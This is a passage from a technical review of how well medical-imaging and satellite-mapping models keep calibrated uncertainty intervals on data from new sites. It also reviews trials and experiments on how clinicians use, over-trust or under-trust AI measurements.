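| Weeks 28 to 42 | 85.6% | 78.1% | 4.3 days | 5.0 days |

If a hospital in the second study used this band as a 90% interval, it would cover only about 85% of cases. The band would have to be widened to roughly eight days either side to reach 90%. It was already too narrow for late pregnancies in the original study, and in the second study it missed more than one in five of them.

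The shift was mild because both studies used the same scanning protocol and ultrasound machines, and trained sonographers took all the images. The pregnancies differed more, with 11.8% of births preterm in the second study compared with 2.8% in the first test group. The average error at the six sites ranged from 3.6 to 4.6 days. Accuracy could drop more at a clinic with a different machine and less experienced staff.

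Benson, Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence*, describe a model that outputs an uncertainty estimate for each image. The team, which included the manufacturer GE HealthCare, trained it on over two million images from Australia, India and the UK. They call the uncertainty estimate well calibrated, but their results section reports average errors, not coverage.

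Those errors were 1.5 days on British scans, 2.2 on Australian scans and 3.5 on Indian scans. To stay calibrated, the stated uncertainty would have to be more than twice as large on Indian scans as on British ones. The usual measurements of the fetus were also least accurate on the Indian scans, so these scans may simply have been harder, for example because they were taken later in pregnancy. All three countries also supplied training images, so this is a weaker test than one on scans from a new country.

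When this program reads a video, it combines the images until the uncertainty of its estimate is low enough, which took a median of 24 seconds. If the model understated its uncertainty on an unfamiliar machine, the program could stop too early and report a poor estimate as final.

### Brain age on unfamiliar scanners

Brain-age models predict a person's age from an MRI scan. Researchers treat a predicted age above the person's real age as a possible sign of disease. Ernsting, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *From Group-Differences to Single-Subject Probability*, trained such a model on 10,691 people in a German population study. They used quantile regression with dropout and set the final widths of the prediction intervals by conformal prediction on 1,000 calibration cases. They also tested the model on 6,103 people from four other datasets.

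The average error in the German study was 2.92 years. Holding out one imaging centre at a time raised it only to 2.94 years, but all the centres had identical scanners, so this is weak evidence of accuracy at other hospitals. In IXI, a collection from three London hospitals with scanners from other manufacturers, the error was 4.40 years. The four outside collections also covered a wider range of ages than the training data.

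If errors follow a normal curve, fixed-length intervals that cover 90% in Germany would cover about 72% in the London collection. Coverage could stay at 90% only if the intervals were about 50% longer in London or were already longer than necessary in Germany. Ernsting and colleagues say that the guarantee holds "for every participant" and refer to a supplementary figure for coverage. The main results don't include interval lengths, so readers can't tell from them how much precision was lost to achieve this coverage.

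The claim about every participant is also too strong, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average and does not extend to new scanners. Good coverage on four outside datasets would be encouraging evidence about those datasets only.

Ernsting and colleagues convert a person's position in the predicted range into a probability of accelerated brain ageing. If a new scanner made every brain look three years older, an overconfident model would give healthy people high probabilities, and its error would look like illness. *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples* proposes adjusting such ranges with a calibration sample from the new site.

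Samanta, Shafiei and colleagues (2026) report both coverage and interval length in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Brain Age Predictions via Conformal Prediction*, but they tested the intervals within a single collection of people aged 6 to 22, which they split at random 100 times. The 90% intervals had a median coverage of 91% and a length of 7.36 years, nearly half the age range in the data. These intervals are already long, so a loss of accuracy at a new site could leave them with little useful information.

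Testing a model on data from the study that supplied its training scans may be enough if the model will only be used within that study. *Uncertainty-Aware Body Composition Analysis with Deep Regression Ensembles on UK Biobank MRI* (Langner, 2021) estimated six measurements of fat and body composition from scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Predicting a variance and combining several networks both improved the calibration. The model was intended to measure future UK Biobank scans, and the study planned more than 120,000 of them. A hospital that wanted to use the model would need to test it again on its own scans.

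### When the labels change as well

Even the ejection fraction values treated as correct can differ between datasets. *Weakly supervised anatomical feature learning for cross-dataset ejection fraction estimation* compares two public collections of heart ultrasound. EchoNet-Dynamic has 10,030 videos from Stanford University, and its public description doesn't specify exactly how clinicians calculated the ejection fraction. CAMUS has 500 patients, and its values were calculated by combining two views of the heart.

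A constant difference between the two hospitals' labels would lower coverage just as a systematic error in the model does, even if the network analysed the new images as well as the old ones. Low coverage in an outside test could therefore reflect a difference between clinicians. Adjusting the model to the new labels would restore coverage, but it would not show which hospital's values were closer to the truth.

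### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it from photographs on a scale that runs from 0 (none) through 3 (severe) to 4 (new, abnormal blood vessels). In *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction*, Hasan, Nayeem and Alghamdi (2026) measured what happens to coverage when a grading model is used on a different collection of photographs.

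The models were trained on 2,930 photographs from APTOS, a collection from an Indian eye hospital, and calibrated on 366 more. They then graded another 366 APTOS photographs and 455 from IDRiD, a collection from a different Indian eye clinic. No IDRiD photographs were used for training or calibration.

Hasan and colleagues compared four ways of building the conformal set of possible grades for each photograph:

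- LAC includes every grade whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold.
- APS adds grades from the most to the least probable until their total probability is high enough.
- RAPS does the same but penalises large sets.
- The ordinal method starts from the most probable grade and adds only neighbouring grades.

The table gives the results for a small network called EfficientNet-B0, with a target coverage of 90%. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

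| Method | Coverage, APTOS | Average grades per set, APTOS | Coverage, IDRiD | Average grades per set, IDRiD | Coverage of severe cases, IDRiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAC | 90.5% | 1.20 | 65.7% | 1.39 | 30.2% |
| APS | 92.8% | 1.36 | 71.0% | 1.65 | 43.1% |
| RAPS | 91.7% | 1.27 | 66.9% | 1.48 | 33.3% |
| Ordinal | 94.0% | 1.51 | 76.6% | 1.87 | 71.0% |

The calibration set was small, but with 366 cases chance would move the realised coverage by only a point or two. The sets grew on the unfamiliar photographs, so the network's probabilities reflected some of the difficulty, but the sets grew far too little to keep coverage at 90%. For severe disease, LAC did barely better than guessing, since random sets averaging 1.39 grades would contain the correct grade 28% of the time.

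Severe cases made up about 5% of the APTOS training photographs and 18% of IDRiD, but this difference does not fully explain the drop. Without the severe cases, LAC still covers only about 74% of the IDRiD photographs.

A third collection, Messidor-2, supports the same conclusion. Its 1,744 photographs have a mix of grades closer to that of APTOS, with 58% healthy eyes and 4% severe cases. When Hasan and colleagues tested a different type of network, a vision transformer, on Messidor-2, coverage with APS fell from 92.0% to 63.2%. Differences in the photographs, or in how the graders judged them, probably mattered more here than the number of severe cases. The result also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

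The ordinal method improved coverage of severe cases most. Severe disease lies between two other grades, so a set that expands outwards from a nearby prediction tends to include it. The method did not help with grade 4, which is at the end of the scale, and it produced the largest sets. With a larger network, ResNet-50, and a 95% target, its coverage of severe cases reached 94.5%, but each set contained an average of 3.03 of the five grades.

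Grading differs from regression in ways that affect how far these figures apply to regression models. A missed grade is an error of at least one disease stage, whereas a regression interval can miss a volume by a fraction of a millilitre. A grading network also assigns a probability to every grade, so its sets can grow when the probability is spread over several grades, while a fixed-length conformal interval cannot grow. The ordinal sets most resemble regression intervals because both cover an unbroken part of a scale, but the ordinal method's 77% coverage on IDRiD is still not a reliable forecast of a heart model's coverage.

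*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a much larger drop for models that predict kidney disease from patient data without images. Conformal coverage fell from 97% on the original data to between 22% and 25% on hospital records from another source, against a target of 90%. One model gave a single answer for every patient in the new data, which made it look certain, but it was wrong about roughly three quarters of them.

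The paper recommends coverage as a warning signal that operators can understand. Measuring coverage requires images with known answers, which a site can also use to recalibrate. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, 1,000 labelled external images were enough to bring coverage to 90.2%, against a target of 90%.

### Larger pretrained models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on very many images, and adapt it to their task with far fewer labelled examples than they would need to train a network from scratch. If the pretraining images came from many hospitals, the network might learn features that don't depend on which hospital an image came from.

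In *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024) tested this on 10,616 prostate biopsies. The slides came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, which prepare and scan tissue differently. Grades from 0 to 5 describe how aggressive the cancer looks.

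Researchers kept 11 pathology foundation models fixed and trained small grading models on top of them. They measured agreement with the labels using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the foundation model UNI, kappa was 0.89 when training and test slides came from both the Dutch and Swedish sites. It fell to 0.25 when the grading model was trained only on Dutch slides and tested on Swedish ones. Training and testing within either site gave results similar to the pooled figure, so the drop came from the change of site.

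A change in the mix of grades was not the main cause of the drop, since giving both sites equal numbers of every grade reduced it only slightly and changing the mix within the Dutch data did limited harm. More Dutch training slides improved results on Dutch slides but not consistently on Swedish ones. More pretraining did not reliably help either. Virchow2 was pretrained on 3.1 million slides, twice as many as its predecessor, but the newer models as a group improved only modestly and inconsistently across sites.

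When Gustafsson and Rantalainen plotted the internal representations of the slides, slides from the two sites formed separate clusters for every model but separated much less clearly by cancer grade. A score based on feature-space density might therefore flag Swedish slides as unfamiliar, but using it could mean rejecting nearly all of them. Adding a small share of Swedish slides to the training data brought performance close to that of training on Swedish slides alone.

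These experiments measured accuracy, not uncertainty, and an inaccurate model can still be calibrated. But at a kappa of 0.25, calibrated prediction sets would probably have to include most of the grades.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, did measure how well models' confidence matched their accuracy, and their results are more favourable. They trained 420 models on eight classification tasks, including tasks using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, and tested them under realistic shifts such as a change of scanner. Models adapted from foundation models were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, regardless of calibration method. The researchers found in a further comparison that the gain came from pretraining, not network size. Averaging several models improved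 calibration further.

They also found that adding photographs of unrelated textures to the calibration data (about a tenth of its size) improved single models' calibration under shift, even for medical images. But it often worsened their calibration on data without shift, and it tended to harm averaged models. The textures probably make a model more cautious in general, which helps only if it would otherwise be too confident.

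### Underconfidence at home

Some recent classifiers start out with too little confidence. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three recent image networks with three older ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They measured the average gap between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. ConvNeXt, a recent network, was right 86.2% of the time but had a gap of 9.4 percentage points because its stated confidence was too low. The Vision Transformer, an older network, was right 81.8% of the time and had a gap of 3.8 points.

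On a newly collected version of ImageNet, the gap between accuracy and average confidence shrank by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the recent networks and grew by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones. A shift in the data usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. If a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%, and a shift lowers these figures to 76% and 73%, the gap narrows from nine points to three even though the predictions are less accurate.

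The initial underconfidence therefore provides a margin of safety, which recalibration on the home data removes. For ConvNeXt, a single correction factor reduced the gap on the home data from 9.4 points to 1.6. For EVA, another recent network, the same kind of correction made the gap 1.8 and 3.4 points larger under the two most severe levels of artificial image damage than it was without correction. The calibration step in the benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues also left the regression models with no margin when the images changed.

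Hekler and colleagues warn against applying the ImageNet results to medicine. They adapted four of the networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. On these images, convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns, were more accurate and better calibrated than transformers, regardless of the networks' age. When the researchers artificially degraded the skin images, calibration worsened along with accuracy in the recent networks too. They attribute the recent networks' robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images, which few medical tasks have.

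Pretraining therefore seems to reduce miscalibration under data shift without removing it. All of this evidence concerns classifiers. A regression network learns its variance or quantiles from a different loss, so a developer who adapts a foundation model to measure hearts would still need to count how often the true values fall outside the predicted intervals at another hospital.

### Maps of wealth, buildings and forests

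Satellite models also lose coverage when they are applied to a new country, as the benchmark's wealth and building data showed. Even a map with correct average coverage can mislead aid agencies, because regression models tend to pull extreme values towards the mean.

The pull follows from making the best average prediction. Suppose a village's satellite image is consistent with a range of wealth levels, and the model predicts their average. Let $R^2$ be the share of variation in wealth that the estimates explain, $\mu$ the overall mean, $y$ the true wealth and $\hat y$ the estimate. If the estimates and true values follow a joint normal distribution, then

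$$E[\hat y\mid y]=\mu+R^2\,(y-\mu)$$

For the African wealth maps of Yeh and colleagues, $R^2$ was about 0.7 in countries excluded from training. Under these assumptions, a village two standard deviations below the mean gets an average estimate only 1.4 below it. The next table shows the effect on 90% intervals that are exactly calibrated over all villages:

| True wealth of the village | Average estimate | Coverage |
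|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 95% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 0.7 below | 90% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 1.4 below | 74% |
| 3 standard deviations below | 2.1 below | 50% |

In nearly all the misses among the poorest villages, the whole interval is above the true value. Stretching the estimates away from the mean would remove the bias, but it would also increase the typical error by about a fifth.

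How much this matters depends on how an agency uses the map. If the agency helps every village below a fixed poverty line, and a tenth of villages are truly below it, the map would place only about 6% of villages below the line. The agency could instead choose the tenth of villages with the lowest estimates. Shrinking every estimate doesn't change their order, so this avoids the problem of scale. But by the same calculation, this group would include only about 60% of the truly poorest tenth, and the remaining places would go to villages that were less poor.

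*A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (2026) finds the same tendency in medical images: a model that estimates age from CT scans of the collarbone overestimates the age of younger people and underestimates that of older ones. Authorities use such estimates to decide whether someone is legally an adult, taking the lower end of the interval as the minimum age. A minor wrongly placed above 18 could lose the protections due to a child. With 90% intervals, one of 38 minors had a minimum age above 18. With so few minors, this result is also consistent with a true rate of almost 14%.

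Maps of forest height and biomass (the mass of living vegetation) extend measurements from a limited number of places to a whole region. If their models predict averages in the same way, the tallest forests will look too short and the sparsest too dense. These errors can partly cancel over a region that resembles the training data, but not in a country where most of the forest is unusually tall, so an estimate of that country's stored carbon would be too low.

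Errors that neighbouring places share also make estimates of regional averages overconfident. If the estimates for 50 villages each have an independent error of 0.55 standard deviations of wealth, a 90% interval for their average extends only about 0.13 either side. If unfamiliar roofs or farmland also make every estimate in the district 0.3 too high, that interval will almost always miss the true average, because averaging, as in an ensemble, reduces the independent errors but not the shared one.

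### Marking where a map does not apply

One response is to mark the places that differ too much from the training data. Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed such a method, the area of applicability, in 2021. It describes each place by the variables that the model uses, such as rainfall or vegetation, and gives more weight to those that matter most to the predictions. It then calculates a dissimilarity index:

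$$\text{DI}=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest training place}}{\text{average distance between training places}}$$

These distances measure differences in the variables rather than distance on the ground, so a far-off region with a similar landscape can score well. To set the threshold, researchers use cross-validation, repeatedly holding out part of the training data. They calculate an index for each held-out place from its distance to the remaining ones, and use the largest index, ignoring outliers, as the threshold. Places above the threshold fall outside the area of applicability, and the cross-validation error is no longer a reasonable guide there.

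The index needs no true values, so a mapmaker can calculate it for a country without surveys. But it measures how similar a place is to the training data, and two places that look alike from above can differ in wealth. The nearest-neighbour score in the benchmark works on a similar principle. It hardly raised coverage on the wealth data and lowered coverage on the aerial photographs.

Districts left blank on a map because they are unlike the training data may be the ones that survey teams rarely reach, and an agency that funds only mapped districts would pass over them. The agency would need another way to assess them, such as a short household survey, which would also supply true values for checking the map.

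A cardiologist who doubts a measurement can order another scan for that patient, but officials using a wealth map may make one decision for thousands of villages without visiting any of them. If the map overestimates a poor village's wealth, families there lose aid and may never learn that a model was involved.

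## Experiments on how clinicians use AI measurements and stated uncertainty

An overconfident interval harms a patient only if it changes what a clinician does. Suppose a model estimates an ejection fraction of 38% for a patient who would be a candidate for a defibrillator at 35% or less. The cardiologist has little reason to order an MRI scan if the 90% interval is 36% to 40%, but a second measurement is the obvious next step if it is 28% to 48%.

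If errors are normally distributed, the chance that the true value is 35% or lower is less than 1% under the narrow interval and 31% under the wide one. If the wide interval is calibrated, about 31 of every 100 patients with this estimate are at or below the threshold, and a cardiologist who trusted the narrow interval would scan none of them.

Cardiologists usually look at the images too. The most accurate way to combine two independent, unbiased estimates is to give the model's number the weight

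$$w=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_m^2}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the cardiologist's errors and $\sigma_m$ that of the model's. Suppose the cardiologist reads 31% and has a $\sigma_c$ of 6 points. The narrow interval implies a $\sigma_m$ of 1.2 points, so the model's number gets a weight of 0.96 and the combined estimate is about 38%. The wide interval implies 6.1 points, which gives a weight of 0.49 and an estimate of about 34%, on the other side of the threshold. A cardiologist who reasoned perfectly would therefore still be misled by a false width, and training in critical thinking would not help.

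Clinicians may give a model's number more or less weight than its interval justifies. Experimenters can measure this weight by recording a clinician's estimate before and after seeing the model's number, but they rarely do. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI and found two that measured this weight.

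### Trials that gave readers a number

*Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) is the largest trial of AI-assisted ejection fraction readings. The researchers randomly assigned 3,495 ultrasound examinations at a Los Angeles hospital to a first reading by an AI model or by a sonographer, a specialist who takes and measures the scans. Ten cardiologists then made the final readings. They saw the whole examination and could adjust the traced outline of the ventricle, but they did not know whether a person or a model had traced it. The model was trained only on Stanford videos, so the trial also tested it at a new hospital.

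| Outcome | AI first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Final reading more than 5 points from the first | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average change from first to final reading | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Change that crossed the 35% threshold | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Average difference from an earlier cardiologist's reading | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |
| Cardiologist's median time | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

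The AI also saved the sonographer's work, a median of about two minutes per examination.

Fewer changes could mean that the AI's first readings were better or that the cardiologists accepted them too easily. The blinding makes it unlikely that they deferred to the AI because it was an AI. When asked, they guessed the source correctly for 32% of examinations, guessed wrongly for 24% and were unsure about the rest. But people tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. In both groups, the final reading was much closer to the first reading than to the earlier cardiologist's reading, which He and colleagues take as a sign of anchoring.

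The comparison with the earlier reading also favours the AI, and it is fairer because the cardiologist who made that reading had not seen the trial's first reading. It also shows how much cardiologists differ, since an average difference of 7.23 points between two independent readings corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.4 points for each reading, close to the 6 points assumed in the example above.

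The trial had no MRI measurements to serve as true values, so it could not determine how often cardiologists accepted a wrong number. The 1.3% of AI readings that crossed the threshold include only errors, or at least disagreements, that a cardiologist acted on, not errors that a cardiologist overlooked.

The AI's advantage was also smallest on poor-quality images, where uncertainty matters most. The average change on these images was 4.2 points with the AI and 4.3 with sonographers, and the trial excluded another 274 examinations because their images were too poor to trace. Corrections to the AI's measurements also varied more in size. The root-mean-square change, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, was nearly the same for both, at 6.2 points with the AI and 6.4 with sonographers. Cardiologists apparently corrected the AI less often, but sometimes by a lot. A useful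 uncertainty estimate would flag those large errors, but the cardiologists saw only a tracing and its ejection fraction.

*AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs* (Ridley, 2021) describes a similar randomized trial for bone age, led by David Eng of Stanford University. At six American centres, 93 radiologists read 792 hand X-rays with an AI estimate and 739 without one. According to Stanford's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, the radiologists knew the estimate came from an AI, and their own reading was final. The researchers compared each reading with that of a panel of four experts.

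With the AI, the average error fell from 5.95 to 5.36 months, and the share of readings off by more than two years fell from 1.8% to 0.5%. The median reading time fell from 142 to 102 seconds. In an editorial on the trial, the radiologist David Rubin wrote that the gain in accuracy was too small to matter clinically. The drop in very large errors may matter more to patients than the change in the average, although it affects only about one reading in 80.

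Accuracy fell at one of the six centres. Its radiologists were better than those elsewhere, but they relied on the AI too little and more often changed an accurate AI estimate for the worse.

Two of the trial's X-rays show why it is hard to judge how much to rely on the AI. The radiologists who read them did not see the AI's estimates. For one girl, the panel's bone age was 41 months, the AI's was 46 and the radiologist's was 69, so adopting the AI's estimate would have cut the error from 28 months to 5. For one boy, the panel's was 100.5 months, the AI's was 126 and the radiologist's was 105, so adopting the AI's estimate would have raised the error from 4.5 months to 25.5. A radiologist could not tell from the AI's and their own estimates alone which AI estimate to trust. A wider uncertainty interval for the boy might have helped, but equally narrow intervals for both children would have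 encouraged the radiologist to accept both estimates.

A smaller experiment in Taipei found a larger benefit. In *Artificial intelligence algorithm improves radiologists' bone age assessment accuracy* (Chang, Chou and colleagues, 2025), six radiologists read the same 200 X-rays with and without an AI estimate, in sessions a month apart. The radiologists' average error fell from 0.74 years without the estimate to 0.46 with it. Using a cut-off of one year, the researchers counted 16.8% of readings as improved and 2.3% as worse.

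The model alone had an average error of 0.26 years, lower than that of any radiologist using it. The junior radiologist who rejected its estimates least often was the most accurate of the six with AI, and the senior radiologists rejected the most. Chang and colleagues conclude that less experienced readers are more prone to defer to the AI, but deferring was the best choice in this experiment. The conditions favoured the model because nearly 2,000 of its training images came from the same hospital as the test images, and the same kind of expert pair, a senior radiologist and a senior endocrinologist, had rated both. At a hospital where the model's errors were larger, deferring to it as readily would make readings worse, and the radiologists might not notice.

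### What readers do with wrong output

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over evidence that contradicts it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice. Most of these experiments use mammograms, which radiologists rate for suspicion of cancer on a standard scale called BI-RADS.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

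*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, with and without AI. In some cases, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The last two columns of the table show how often readers correctly called the scan unremarkable in those cases.

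| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right advice | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong advice | Scans called unremarkable, no AI | Scans called unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments. It fully protected the aneurysm readers from wrong advice, but each group made only 30 readings in each condition. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong.

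The mammography figures probably overstate the effect of the advice. Dratsch and colleagues had no comparison readings made without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging reports. If the 12 mammograms with wrong advice were harder than the others, accuracy would have been lower on them anyway. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI system was simulated and that the study's figures cannot be applied directly to practice. A model that was wrong in 30% of cases would also give attentive users many chances to notice its errors.

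According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final analysis covered 60 cases. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intently, making 0.44 fixations per second with AI compared with 0.47 without it.

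False alarms did not have the same effect. Where the AI had marked something harmless, the readers' median specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. Readers can inspect a false mark and reject it, but they have no mark to check when the AI misses a cancer. By analogy, a narrow uncertainty interval around a wrong volume may do more harm than a wide one around a correct volume. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment had only 14 missed cancers and every reader used the AI in the second round.

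AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan tested subtler errors. They changed 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. Six radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36% of these cases when they saw it before judging the image. When they saw it after making their own judgment, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 34% of these cases. When the wrong rating came first, the least experienced radiologists followed it in 42% of cases and the most experienced in 30%.

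These errors most resemble those of an overconfident regression model, whose wrong numbers will often be close enough to the truth to look reasonable, although BI-RADS uses categories rather than continuous measurements. A trial registered in 2025 and listed in Syfrah's *AI-Assisted Bone Age Assessment* tests wrong measurements directly. Radiologists in Taipei receive either a model's actual bone age estimates or the same numbers assigned at random, without knowing that some are fake. The trial record, last updated in April 2026, gives no results. Random numbers will often be obviously wrong, such as a teenager's bone age for a toddler's hand, so the trial may underestimate how readily radiologists accept an error of a year or two.

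There is even less evidence from ultrasound. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, notes that no comparable experiment has given them deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

### What changes when clinicians see the uncertainty

Dratsch suggests in an RSNA article that displaying the probability of each output could reduce automation bias. A radiologist who sees 55% next to one rating and 98% next to another can spend more time on the first. This works only if ratings with lower probabilities are wrong more often.

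Jackson and colleagues found only two studies on the effect of telling clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this improved diagnostic performance overall, but performance fell when the reported certainty was high. Jackson and colleagues suggest automation bias as a possible reason. In the other, when the AI's certainty was low, experts benefited from an explanation of its advice but non-experts did not.

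In the first of these results, clinicians apparently used the stated certainty, and on average it helped them. But the harm came with high certainty, which an overconfident model outputs too often. If a model makes more errors at a new hospital but its stated certainty doesn't fall, showing that certainty could do more harm than good there.

Clinicians may also ignore a warning that an AI system is unreliable. The review for sonographers describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after such a warning. Unlike an interval for one patient, though, a general warning does not indicate which outputs to doubt.

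Several studies looked at explanations instead of uncertainty, often using heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that most affected the model's output. In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice 18% of the time with heatmaps, down from 36% without them. The heatmaps always came in the last of three rounds with the same images, so practice may account for some of the improvement. In a study reported in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, physicians who got explanations specific to the image were right 93% of the time when the AI was right and 24% when it was wrong, compared with 85% and 26% for general explanations of the system. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies on explanations and performance, of which five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline.

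AI output can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. The paper describes this as possible passive reassurance, since the residents felt surer without having found anything new in the image. A narrow uncertainty interval could similarly reassure a cardiologist whose own reading happened to agree with a wrong estimate.

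*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy outside imaging. Clinicians were correct 62.5% of the time when an AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40% when it suggested the wrong one, but their confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy. The paper also reports that they were significantly more confident with the AI than without it, although its p-value of 0.058 is slightly above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

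Clinicians can also trust AI too little. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies, but it also describes clinicians who dismissed alerts and others who lost trust in an AI after seeing it make errors, even though its performance was still within the expected range. Even calibrated intervals sometimes exclude the true value. A cardiologist who expects them always to contain it might stop using them after the first miss, and one who sees wide intervals for most patients might stop reading them.

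*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (Hagos, Suutala and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction sets, the equivalent of intervals for diagnoses, with the labels that four experts gave to 438 images of cervical cells. The sets often included diagnoses that none of the experts had chosen, and they did not reflect the experts' disagreements well. The usual coverage figure does not show this, because it measures only how often the sets contain the correct label. The sets were also better at showing that an image was ambiguous than at detecting images unlike the training data. The study did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with the sets.

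The effect of displayed uncertainty on reading time is also unclear. In the trials by Eng and by He and colleagues, AI measurements shown without uncertainty saved readers time. In the Nottingham experiment, the median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no AI marks to 34 seconds with four or more. In the Applied Radiology report, image-specific explanations reduced the time physicians spent considering the AI's advice, but physicians accepted the advice faster whether it was right or wrong. A useful interval should slow readers down on doubtful cases by sending them back to the image, so a hospital that judged the display only by average reading time could favor an overconfident model.

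### The missing experiment on intervals that are too short

None of these studies gave clinicians a prediction interval around a measurement, so none compared a calibrated interval with one that was too narrow. The review by Jackson and colleagues covers studies up to May 2025 and excludes those with fewer than 30 participants, so smaller or more recent tests may exist. For now, the claim by Gustafsson and colleagues that overconfident uncertainty estimates create false security rests on indirect evidence that readers follow plausible wrong output and, in one study, did worse when the AI's stated certainty was high.

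A fairly simple direct test would have cardiologists read the same scans with the model's estimate alone, with a calibrated interval added, or with an interval half as long. MRI would provide the true ejection fractions. The researchers would record each cardiologist's reading before and after they saw the model's output, and whether they ordered another scan. The most informative patients would be those with ejection fractions near 35% whose true value lay outside the short interval but inside the calibrated one.

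If the cardiologists ignored the length of the interval, an overconfident model would do little harm beyond that of its wrong estimates, but a calibrated interval would also do little good. If they used the length, the intervals would cause both benefit and harm, and which was greater would depend on the intervals' coverage at the cardiologists' own hospital.

Clinicians are unlikely to discover poor coverage through experience, because few patients have a second measurement that would reveal a miss. They may not learn even from the misses they do see. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, although its experiments were simplified and involved a choice between giving and withholding a treatment.

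## Devices in clinical use and what regulators ask of them

Hospitals already use software that measures bones, hearts and brains from images. How much a clinician can learn about the uncertainty of its measurements depends on what the manufacturer displays and what evidence regulators ask for before it goes on sale.

### What the software tells its user

Martin and colleagues summarise the accuracy of the bone-age program BoneXpert as a root-mean-square error over many children. A radiologist who wants an error range for one child can only use that same figure, although errors differ between groups. The program also rejects some images, but its limit on edge sharpness excluded only about 0.6% of the RSNA collection. An ordinary-looking X-ray of a child from an unfamiliar population would pass this check.

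In the trial by He and colleagues, the model gave cardiologists a traced outline of the ventricle and a single estimate of ejection fraction, with no range. Cardiologists can check whether the outline follows the chamber wall, but if the wall is blurred, the outline doesn't show how far off the estimate might be.

Benson and colleagues worked with GE HealthCare to develop a program that estimates gestational age and stops analyzing a scan once its uncertainty estimate is low enough. Sonographers therefore depend on that uncertainty estimate even if they never look at it.

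Brain volumetry programs such as NeuroQuant and icobrain compare the volume of a brain structure with its volume in healthy people of similar age. The resulting normal range describes how much healthy people differ from each other, though it is easily mistaken for a prediction interval. Suppose a patient's hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, measures at the 5th percentile. If the standard deviation of the measurement error is half the standard deviation of volume among healthy people, a 90% interval for the true volume runs from about the 1st to the 21st percentile, so a hippocampus that looks abnormally small could have an unremarkable volume.

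### Surveys, recalls and incident reports

There is little public information about how such products perform at new hospitals. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed on the market. The summaries for 93 of them did not report an evaluation at more than one site. Some makers may have run such tests without publishing them.

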